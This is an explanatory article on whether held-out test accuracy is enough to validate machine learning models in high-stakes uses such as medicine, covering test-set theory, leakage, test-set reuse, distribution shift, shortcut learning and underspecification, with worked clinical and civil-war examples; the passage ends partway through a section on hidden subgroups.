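# Is held-out accuracy enough? Testing and monitoring machine learning in high-stakes uses

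## What does a held-out test show?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Its developer, the organisation that builds or supplies it, gathers past cases with known answers, such as chest X-rays with the diagnoses that doctors eventually reached. An algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs closely match those answers. Hospitals use such models to read scans and identify patients who are getting worse, car makers use them to detect pedestrians, and banks use them to score borrowers. Many wrong outputs are trivial, but in medicine, driving or aviation they can injure or kill someone.

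The usual evidence that a model works is its accuracy on held-out data, the cases the developer withheld from the training algorithm. The check is easy to run, gives the same result whoever runs it, and has been relied on by researchers for almost forty years. Whether it is adequate where errors do serious harm depends first on what it measures.

### From past cases to new ones

A model can score perfectly on its training data and still be useless on new cases. For example, a model that only stores each training case with its answer makes no errors on those cases but has no basis for an answer when a new patient arrives. Developers therefore split their data into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, on which they count its errors. Practitioners call this the holdout method.

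Two philosophers of science, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what the procedure licenses. They separate the number that a developer can compute from the number that the developer wants. The computable one is the empirical error, the average over the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $n$ is the number of test cases, $x_i$ is the input for one case (the X-ray), $y_i$ is the true answer, and $\ell$ is a rule that assigns a penalty to each prediction. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is one minus that share.

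The number that the developer wants is the expected error, the average over the whole distribution that the test cases came from:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),\,Y)\big]$$

This is the error rate that the developer would find with an endless supply of cases from the same source. Nobody can observe it, so the test score has to serve as an estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the step from the estimate to the real thing:

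1. The test data are independent of the model, so that, for example, no test case played a part in training.
2. The test cases are independent draws from one and the same distribution (statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.").
3. The test set is large enough for the average to settle close to its true value.

These conditions are sufficient, and weaker versions sometimes do. A developer who consults the same test set repeatedly while improving a model violates independence, but the inference can survive if the test set is big enough to absorb the wider margin of error. (Leakage of test information into training is a more serious fault, and a common one.)

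Sample size is the easiest condition to check. With 1,000 test cases and an observed error rate of 10%, the usual 95% interval runs from about 8% to 12%, which is precise enough for many purposes. But the relevant count may be much smaller. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases are patients with the disease and the model finds 18 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Measuring even rarer failures requires far larger samples.

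The requirement of a single distribution causes the most trouble, because nobody can test it directly and the standard procedure makes it look satisfied. When a developer splits a pool of data at random, the two halves match each other by construction, but they may not match next year's patients. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is an example. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness, recounts that the original training digits came from employees of the American Census Bureau and the original test digits from high school students. The creators of MNIST mixed the two sources and split them again. This was sensible for comparing algorithms, but it removed the one feature of the data that could have shown how a model trained on the employees' handwriting performs on the students'.

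Even when all three conditions hold, they support a conclusion about only one learning problem and one source of data. A deployer, the organisation that uses the model on real cases, needs more than that. A hospital that buys a model because of its test score is concluding that its staff should act on the model's output. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as a further inference with its own conditions, which a bigger test set does not help establish: the decision rule has to reflect actual costs and benefits, be fair across subgroups and have no harmful effects on the wider system.

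### How the method became the standard

The holdout method gained much of its authority from a funding problem. Early artificial intelligence researchers promised a great deal. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. In the same decade, J.R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and judged the field prone to "glamor and deceit". According to the statistician David Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), Pierce's verdict reduced American machine translation research to almost nothing for decades.

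DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began a speech recognition programme in 1986, when many agencies were reluctant to pay for AI at all. Its manager, Charles Wayne, proposed stricter evaluation to overcome this reluctance. He enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to prepare shared datasets and graded the programme by performance on them. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, give equal credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM. The result is known as the Common Task Framework. As Donoho describes it, the framework has a public training set, competitors who all work on the same prediction task, and a referee who scores their entries on test data they never see. A public leaderboard usually displays the results.

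In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recall an earlier era of toy demonstrations, judged roughly by whether the audience gasped. Under the new scheme, funders could plot progress on a chart. Kenneth Church remembers that researchers who had at first objected to a test twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Error rates fell, often fast. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the central contest in computer vision, the best reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

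In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) asks why this worked. He grants most of the critics' complaints. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because statisticians said to keep the test set locked away and researchers put it on the internet. He says benchmarks worked anyway because the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size, trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and found the same ranking.

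The accuracy figures do not carry over to new test data. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure and ran many existing models on it. Accuracy dropped by 11% to 14%, but the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan equate the drop with about five years of progress.

The strongest defence of the held-out test is therefore that it is useful for research. Researchers who want to know which of two algorithms is better mostly need a stable ranking. A hospital needs to know how many of its own patients the model will miss. It can't learn that from the model's rank, so it needs the accuracy figure, which failed to replicate.

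Donoho overlooks this gap when he writes that a winning prediction rule has necessarily been tested, "and so is essentially ready for immediate deployment". His own footnote gives a counterexample. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million for the best predictions of its customers' film ratings, after 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams, and it never used the winning algorithm. Nobody was harmed in that case, but the same reasoning applied to a sepsis alarm could harm patients.

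### Ad hoc validation

Validation is ad hoc when a developer tests on whatever labelled data are available, does not list in writing the errors that could hurt people, and decides whether the score is good enough only after seeing it.

Many of the field's standard datasets contain data chosen partly because it was easy to collect. TIMIT, the speech collection that came out of the DARPA programme, holds recordings of 630 people. Most of them worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were male and 92% were white. This was perhaps no great flaw for comparing two speech recognisers in 1990, but it would have made TIMIT useless for estimating how often a recogniser would mishear callers to an emergency line.

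A hazard is a specific way an error can lead to an injury, and without a list of hazards, testers don't know which errors to look for. A vision model loses the same amount of accuracy for missing a pedestrian on the pavement as for missing one crossing the road, though the second error is more likely to injure someone. An acceptance criterion is a threshold that the developer commits to before the test, such as "at least 95% of strokes found, with no more than one false alarm per ten patients". Without one, the developer can describe nearly any result as promising.

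*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sampled 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. In 175 papers the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53, including some of the same papers, used test data from anywhere else. Accuracy was the most common kind of measure, appearing in 76 papers. Only 31 papers reported whether differences between models were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars. The sample contained no fairness analyses, and few papers broke results down by subgroup. Error bars were more common in medical imaging, appearing in ten of 25 papers from MICCAI, the main conference in that field. All 25 used same-distribution test data, and four also used other data.

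The survey is now old, and it covers research papers, not the files that a device maker sends to a regulator. Hutchinson and colleagues do not find the pattern surprising, because researchers evaluate a model to learn about the algorithm behind it, and same-distribution accuracy suits that purpose. Researchers also have incentives to focus on accuracy. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) recommend the Common Task Framework but warn that communities which adopt it tend to pursue one accuracy metric at the expense of everything else. Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), point out that where publication depends on record accuracy, the safe career move is a small improvement to a proven method.

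The danger is that developers of real applications take over the research habit without noticing what it presupposes. Hutchinson and colleagues reconstruct six assumptions that someone has to make before accuracy can stand in for fitness for use:

- Only the consequences of using the model matter, and not, for instance, how the developer obtained the data.
- The setting reduces to inputs and true answers, with no staff, feedback loops or workflow.
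- The inputs are irrelevant once the model has made its prediction, so there is no need to look at results by type of patient.
- All benefits and harms fit on one numerical scale.
- Every error is as bad as every other.
- The test data resemble the data in use.

More careful evaluations usually drop one or two of these and keep the rest. A robustness study may test a model thoroughly on changed data but still give a missed tumour and a needless recall the same weight.

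### Measures of performance

Several of these assumptions concern the choice of measure, and accuracy is only one possible measure. For example, a model used to diagnose a disease usually gives each patient a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Each patient falls into one of four groups: true positives (sick, alarm), false negatives (sick, no alarm), false positives (healthy, alarm) and true negatives (healthy, no alarm).

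| Measure | Definition | Question for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (true positives + true negatives) / all patients | How often is the output right? |
| Sensitivity, or recall | true positives / all sick patients | What share of the sick does the model find? |
| Specificity | true negatives / all healthy patients | What share of the healthy does it leave alone? |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | true positives / all alarms | When the alarm goes off, how often is it right? |

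The double names are a nuisance. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) attributes them to machine learning researchers' habit of using their own terms for quantities that medicine had already named.

Unlike the other four measures, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients who trigger an alarm, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC therefore measures discrimination, the ability to rank cases above non-cases. Hutchinson and colleagues object that it averages over thresholds no clinic would ever use, and would rather see precision and recall at a range of stated thresholds.

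Nor does the AUROC contain any information about whether the probabilities are right. A developer could halve every predicted risk and the AUROC would not move, since the order of the patients stays the same. Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration: of the patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. A common summary is the calibration slope, the coefficient $b$ in a regression of the true outcomes on the model's predictions $\hat{p}$:

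$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

Good calibration requires a slope of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the disease only 75% of the time, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have it 25% of the time. A doctor who withholds treatment when the predicted risk is below 15% would leave the second group untreated, although a quarter of them have the disease.

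In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluations of medical models should focus on discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, which is whether decisions improve on average. They note that published studies report calibration less often than discrimination. They add that calibration may matter less when developers test on the population they trained on, because the model has already adapted to it. Developers are therefore least likely to find a calibration problem in a held-out test, where they are most likely to measure calibration.

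### When the distribution changes

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use. Three named kinds differ in which part of the relation between inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ has changed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. This happens when a hospital starts to admit older patients, provided that an older patient with given test results has the same risk as before. In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. For example, when a model moves from a specialist clinic to general screening, a smaller share of patients are sick, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. In concept drift, the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. This happens when a new treatment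 arrives and the same readings that used to precede death now precede recovery.

Real changes tend to mix the three, and they are easy to miss. Dive into Deep Learning, an online textbook, gives the example of a cancer detector that reaches high accuracy on samples from healthy and sick people. This makes its builder confident, although the people tested in practice may differ considerably from those who gave the samples.

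Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to work through with numbers. Suppose a developer measures a model's sensitivity and specificity at 90% each on a test set that is half sick and half healthy patients. A clinic then uses the model on 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have the disease, and nothing else has changed.

| | Balanced test set of 10,000 | Clinic, 10,000 patients | Same clinic, rule "always healthy" |
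|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 5,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Sick patients found | 4,500 | 180 | 0 |
| False alarms | 500 | 980 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | about 16% | no alarms |

The model finds 180 of the 200 sick patients and raises 980 false alarms among the 9,800 healthy ones. Of its 1,160 alarms, 180 are right. The general formula, with $p$ for the prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease), is

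$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

The model's accuracy was 90% on the test set and 90% in the clinic, so anyone who checked only that figure would report that the model had transferred perfectly, while doctors learned that five in six alarms were false. A rule that calls everybody healthy finds no sick patients, yet it is more accurate than this model whenever prevalence is below 10%, as it was in the clinic. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, warns about this effect, which it calls class imbalance, and *Analysis of Diagnostics (Part I)* (2023) criticizes machine learning for often ignoring prevalence altogether.

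The model can still be useful. A patient with an alarm has about a 16% chance of having the disease, compared with 2% for all patients and about 0.2% for those without an alarm. For half of the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 90% to a little over 98%. Whether the clinic needs that depends on what happens after an alarm. Accepting 980 false alarms to get 180 early diagnoses may be reasonable if an alarm leads to a second blood test, but not if it leads to surgery. Van Calster and colleagues therefore hold that the weight given to false alarms relative to missed cases has to come from the medical decision that the model supports.

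## When is the test score itself wrong?

In the clinic example, the developer had measured sensitivity and specificity correctly, and only the share of sick patients changed. A reported score can also be wrong for patients exactly like those in the test set. This usually happens because information about the test cases has reached the model, or because someone has picked the published result from several.

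### Leakage

Leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that would not be available in real use. It creates a link between inputs and outcomes that exists only in the developer's data, so the model does well on the test but worse on new people. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

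| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The developer scores the model on the cases it was fitted to | Reviewers found this in 27 of 71 medical papers in 2012 |
| Joint pre-processing | The developer fills gaps or rebalances the data before splitting them | A developer copies the few sick patients to balance the data, and copies of one patient end up on both sides of the split |
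| Joint feature selection | The developer uses the test cases to help choose the model's inputs | Reviewers found this in 48 of 71 clinical prediction papers in 2019 |
| Duplicates | The same case is in both sets | Reviewers found this among the faults in papers on COVID-19 chest scans |
| Illegitimate inputs | An input stands in for the outcome | A model that predicts high blood pressure has the use of blood pressure drugs as an input |
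| Temporal leakage | Training data are more recent than test data | Reviewers found this in 11 of 58 software engineering papers |
| Dependent cases | Training and test cases come from the same people | A tissue study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested on patients from the training set |
| Biased test sample | The test set leaves out part of the population | An autism study excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

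Whether a biased test sample counts as leakage is debatable. Earlier writers did not count it, but Kapoor and Narayanan do because it inflates scores in the same way as the other problems on this list. Developers can remove duplicates from existing data, but they have to collect new data to fix a biased sample.

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. Their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. They regard their count as a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But the count can't be used to estimate how common leakage is among all papers, because the list includes only reviews that found errors.

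Leakage can go undetected for a long time, even in prominent work. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, an article in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil, describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that other researchers had cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leak. Leakage also occurs outside academic work. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that it has exaggerated the performance of models that predict child maltreatment.

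### An example from civil war research

To find out how much leakage can change a conclusion, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research that predicts civil wars from facts such as a country's GDP and poverty rate. Of the 124 papers they started with, 12 predicted civil war, split their data into training and test sets, and shared complete data and code. Four of these 12 contained errors. Those four, all published in leading journals, were the only ones to claim that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

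One of them, a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, compared logistic regression with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The preprint of Kapoor and Narayanan's study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, traces how the error arose:

1. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 input variables had no values there at all.
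2. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with an algorithm that estimates missing values from the values that are present. They ran it on the training and test data together, and they included the outcome, war or peace, among the values it could use.
3. The filled-in inputs of the test cases therefore depended on the answers. In the original training data, for example, agricultural exports as a share of GDP had overlapped considerably between war and peace. Among the filled-in values the two groups were completely separate.
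4. The random forest could pick out the narrow range that contained the filled-in values for peace. Logistic regression can only raise or lower the predicted risk steadily as a variable increases, so it could not exploit that range.

The published AUROC was 0.94 for the random forest and between 0.69 and 0.90 for three logistic regression models. When Kapoor and Narayanan filled in the missing values using only the training data, the random forest's AUROC fell to 0.64, below the best logistic regression model's 0.68.

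They also checked the mechanism in a simulation with one invented variable. They deleted some of its values at random, filled the gaps in the same faulty way, and measured accuracy on the test set. Accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

Two of the other papers reused the filled-in dataset and so had the same error. In one, correcting it lowered the best model's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75, below the 0.79 of a logistic regression model from 2003. In the other, it reduced the complex models' lead from 0.14 to 0.01. Other researchers had already published two critiques of the 2016 paper, and Muchlinski and colleagues had revised their code in response, but nobody had noticed this error. Kapoor and Narayanan say that none of the errors in the four papers could be detected from the text alone.

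Developers can easily make the same mistake with hospital data. Doctors order most tests for only some patients, so patient records are full of gaps that developers have to fill.

### Repeated use of one test set

A developer can avoid leakage of this kind and still get an inflated score by using the same test set too often. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, half of them from sick patients, and a developer tries 1,000 models that guess at random. Every model has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will score about 55%. If the developer keeps the 500 or so models that scored above 50% and has them vote on each case, the vote will score about 71% on this test set but will still be right only half the time on new patients.

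Developers keep a change when the test score goes up and drop it when the score goes down. Some of those increases are luck, so the final score can overstate how well the model will do on new data. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, splits its test data to guard against competitors tuning their models to it. Competitors see their scores on one part on a public leaderboard during the contest, and the other part determines the final ranking. In a contest on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants, the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

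Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed a more general protection in 2015, the reusable holdout. The developer can do anything with the training data but can query the test set only through an algorithm. In its basic form, the algorithm compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the developer learns nothing else about the test cases. If they differ, it returns the test result with random noise added. The noise is added according to differential privacy, a data-protection technique that limits how much any single case can influence the answer. The developer therefore learns whether a model works in general but very little about individual test cases.

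This protection lasts for only a limited number of uses. According to Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, that number grows roughly with the square of the number of test cases, so a test set twice as large allows about four times as many uses. Avrim Blum and Hardt introduced a related method for leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015). According to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), this method can permit severe overfitting when the sample is small, a weakness that matters for medicine.

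### How much does reuse matter in practice?

Reusing a test set inflates scores less than it could in theory, at least in competitions. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, also describes the two scores as generally moving in parallel, though with considerable variance. But *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on Kaggle tasks, reports enough overfitting to the public leaderboard that it uses only the private one.

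The rebuilt ImageNet test set supports the same conclusion, although its result looks at first like a clear case of overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, and found drops in accuracy of 3% to 15% there. They divide the rise in a model's error into three parts. In terms of the empirical error $\hat{R}$ and the expected error $R$,

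$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Sampling error was too small to explain the drop, at about one percentage point either way for the 10,000 new ImageNet pictures. Newer models also lost less accuracy than older ones. If years of tuning to the old test set had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most past test scores to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while the weakest model listed fell by 12.5. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

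That leaves a difference between the old and new distributions, and Recht and colleagues traced much of it to how often workers had picked each picture. Both ImageNet teams had paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given object, and some correct pictures get picked by more workers than others. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set, all correctly labelled. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the new pictures had been picked about as often as the original ones, 3.2 points lower when they had been picked more often, and 2.1 points higher when they were the most often picked. The spread of about 14 points is as wide as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks they tested.

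Recht and colleagues admit that they can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount. Still, their experiment suggests that reusing a test set is a smaller problem than how its cases were chosen. That choice can strongly affect an accuracy figure even when every label is right. A medical test set made up of scans on which all the radiologists agreed may have the same weakness.

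The reassuring results also come from favourable conditions. Kaggle competitors never see the answers to the test cases, and Kaggle limits how often they can submit. In most scientific research, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, the person who builds the model has the entire dataset. A hospital team that tries fifty versions of a model on 20 sick patients lacks the large sample behind the reassuring results, and nobody outside the team withholds the answers or limits the number of attempts.

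### Selective reporting and weak comparisons

Researchers can also mislead readers with correct scores. Suppose a developer trains the same model ten times from different random starting points, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best run will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. If the developer publishes only that run, readers may mistake luck for an improvement.

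In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues compare such habits with those that led to the replication crisis in psychology, where many published findings were not reproduced when other researchers repeated the experiments. Machine learning researchers search for a score that beats the previous record, much as psychologists had searched through possible analyses for a statistically significant result. They can choose how to filter the data after seeing the results, tune their own method more thoroughly than its rivals, or leave out how much the score varies between runs.

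Most comparisons of methods appear in papers that introduce a new method, and these comparisons are usually biased in its favour, according to *Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024), because researchers know their own method best and journals prefer positive results. The paper cites a study of models that predict how long patients survive, in which almost any method, including a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on the datasets, the performance measure and the way results were averaged. It also cites a 2019 review that found no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression in clinical prediction.

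A weak baseline can make a useless model look impressive. In the remaining civil war paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, the best models had an accuracy of 99.0%, compared with 86.1% for a rule that always predicts peace. Some of their inputs directly recorded whether a war was under way. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed that leak, the models scored between 95.7% and 97.5%, still far above 86.1%. But a rule that repeats last year's outcome scores 97.5%, so none of the models was better than assuming that nothing would change. A hospital should similarly ask how much better a model predicts than the patient's last reading or the risk score that doctors already use.

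Estimates of uncertainty are often missing too. Nine of the 12 civil war papers gave neither error bars nor significance tests when they compared models. One of the 12 reported an AUROC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score, so the model could be poor or excellent.

### What better discipline can cure

Most of these faults are avoidable. If an independent evaluator keeps the test data and scores the finished model once, the developer can't use the test cases to select inputs, fill in missing values or tune the model. If the evaluator also publishes every result, the developer can't hide a bad one. The evaluator still needs clinical knowledge to spot an illegitimate input, such as a value that enters the patient's record as a consequence of the diagnosis.

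Preregistration, writing down the analysis before seeing the results, addresses selective reporting. Hardt considers it too restrictive for modern data analysis, in which each step depends on the last. That objection is fair for a model's entire development but barely applies to the final test. The developer can explore the training data freely, then fix the model, measures, baseline and acceptance criteria before the evaluator opens the test set. Herrmann and colleagues similarly argue that researchers present most machine learning experiments as confirmatory when they are exploratory.

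Kapoor and Narayanan propose the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions on which researchers have to justify their claim that there is no leakage. The form would have exposed the leaks in all four civil war papers. However, an outsider can't verify the answers without the code and data, which a commercial developer may refuse to share.

Careful testing can't make up for a small or unrepresentative sample. Kapoor and Narayanan add that dependence between cases is hard to remove when nobody knows its structure. For example, patients who share a ward or a scanner may resemble each other in ways the developer has not recorded.

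Medical researchers have often neglected even basic precautions. Among the reviews of medical papers in the running list, one from 2022 found leakage in 39 of 50 radiology papers, one from 2023 found no separate test set in 27 of 65 papers, and one from 2024 found none in three of 15. These reviews cover different topics and count different faults, so they don't show a trend. The list was last updated in May 2024, too early to show whether medical papers from 2025 and 2026 are any better. It also covers published research, not commercial products, so a hospital that wants to buy a model has to ask the developer who held the test data and how often anyone used them.

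## How can a sound test score still mislead?

Suppose the hospital learns that an independent evaluator held the test cases, scored the finished model once and published the result. The score is then a fair estimate of how often the model errs on cases from the same source. It doesn't show what the model relies on, which patients it fails or how much harm its errors do, and any of these can make a model with an excellent score dangerous.

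### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the collected data but not reliably elsewhere. Randomly splitting that data into training and test sets can't reveal a shortcut, because the same correlation appears in both sets.

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

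Much of the higher figure probably came from recognising the hospital. In the data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, where this ranking is useless, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

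They also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. It could use the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency X-rays from ward X-rays without error. The researchers realised that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers only when they looked through the images.

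To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was to blame, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on held-out X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
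| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on the held-out test and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

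Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups created a nearly worst-case version of this problem by taking X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model. Its 408 positive X-rays came from websites and the figures of scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. The model did well on held-out X-rays but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The results were no better with simpler models, or with stricter labels that marked a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

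DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left/right markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a millionfold. They also made 1,000 swaps with random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect.

A test at another hospital catches a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a model that relied on these might still pass. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, though better data can. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer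 scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those three may contain other shortcuts.

### Underspecification

In the pneumonia study, relying on the hospital raised the test score. In other cases, a model can rely on a shortcut without changing its score. If a marker and a shadow on the lung always appear together in the data, a model can use either one and make the same number of errors. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good held-out performance. Chance may determine which of these models the developer gets.

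D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies had the same design, data and settings and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values, among other things. Their accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The researchers found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pixelated ones, so nobody could have used the test score to choose the more robust copies.

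D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a model that detects eye disease in diabetics. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last training stage, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between versions on this camera than on the standard test set. Two versions had similar calibration on the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get good or bad risk estimates depending on the random starting point. A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy within some skin types varied between versions, but only one type's variation was hard to attribute to chance, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

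A year earlier, the Australian defence scientist Keevers (2019) had already warned in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* that several models can make similar predictions on the test set but different ones outside it. Keevers suggested restricting the conditions in which people use the models.

Because of underspecification, a model retrained on the same data may get the same test score but behave differently on a scanner that the test set did not include. Removing a shortcut that raises the test score means accepting a lower score, but when many models score equally well, one of them may be safer without being less accurate. The developer needs information from outside the test set to find it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly concludes that ordinary training can't guarantee good performance on changed data without additional knowledge about the task.

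### Hidden subgroups

An average score can hide a group of patients on whom the model does badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

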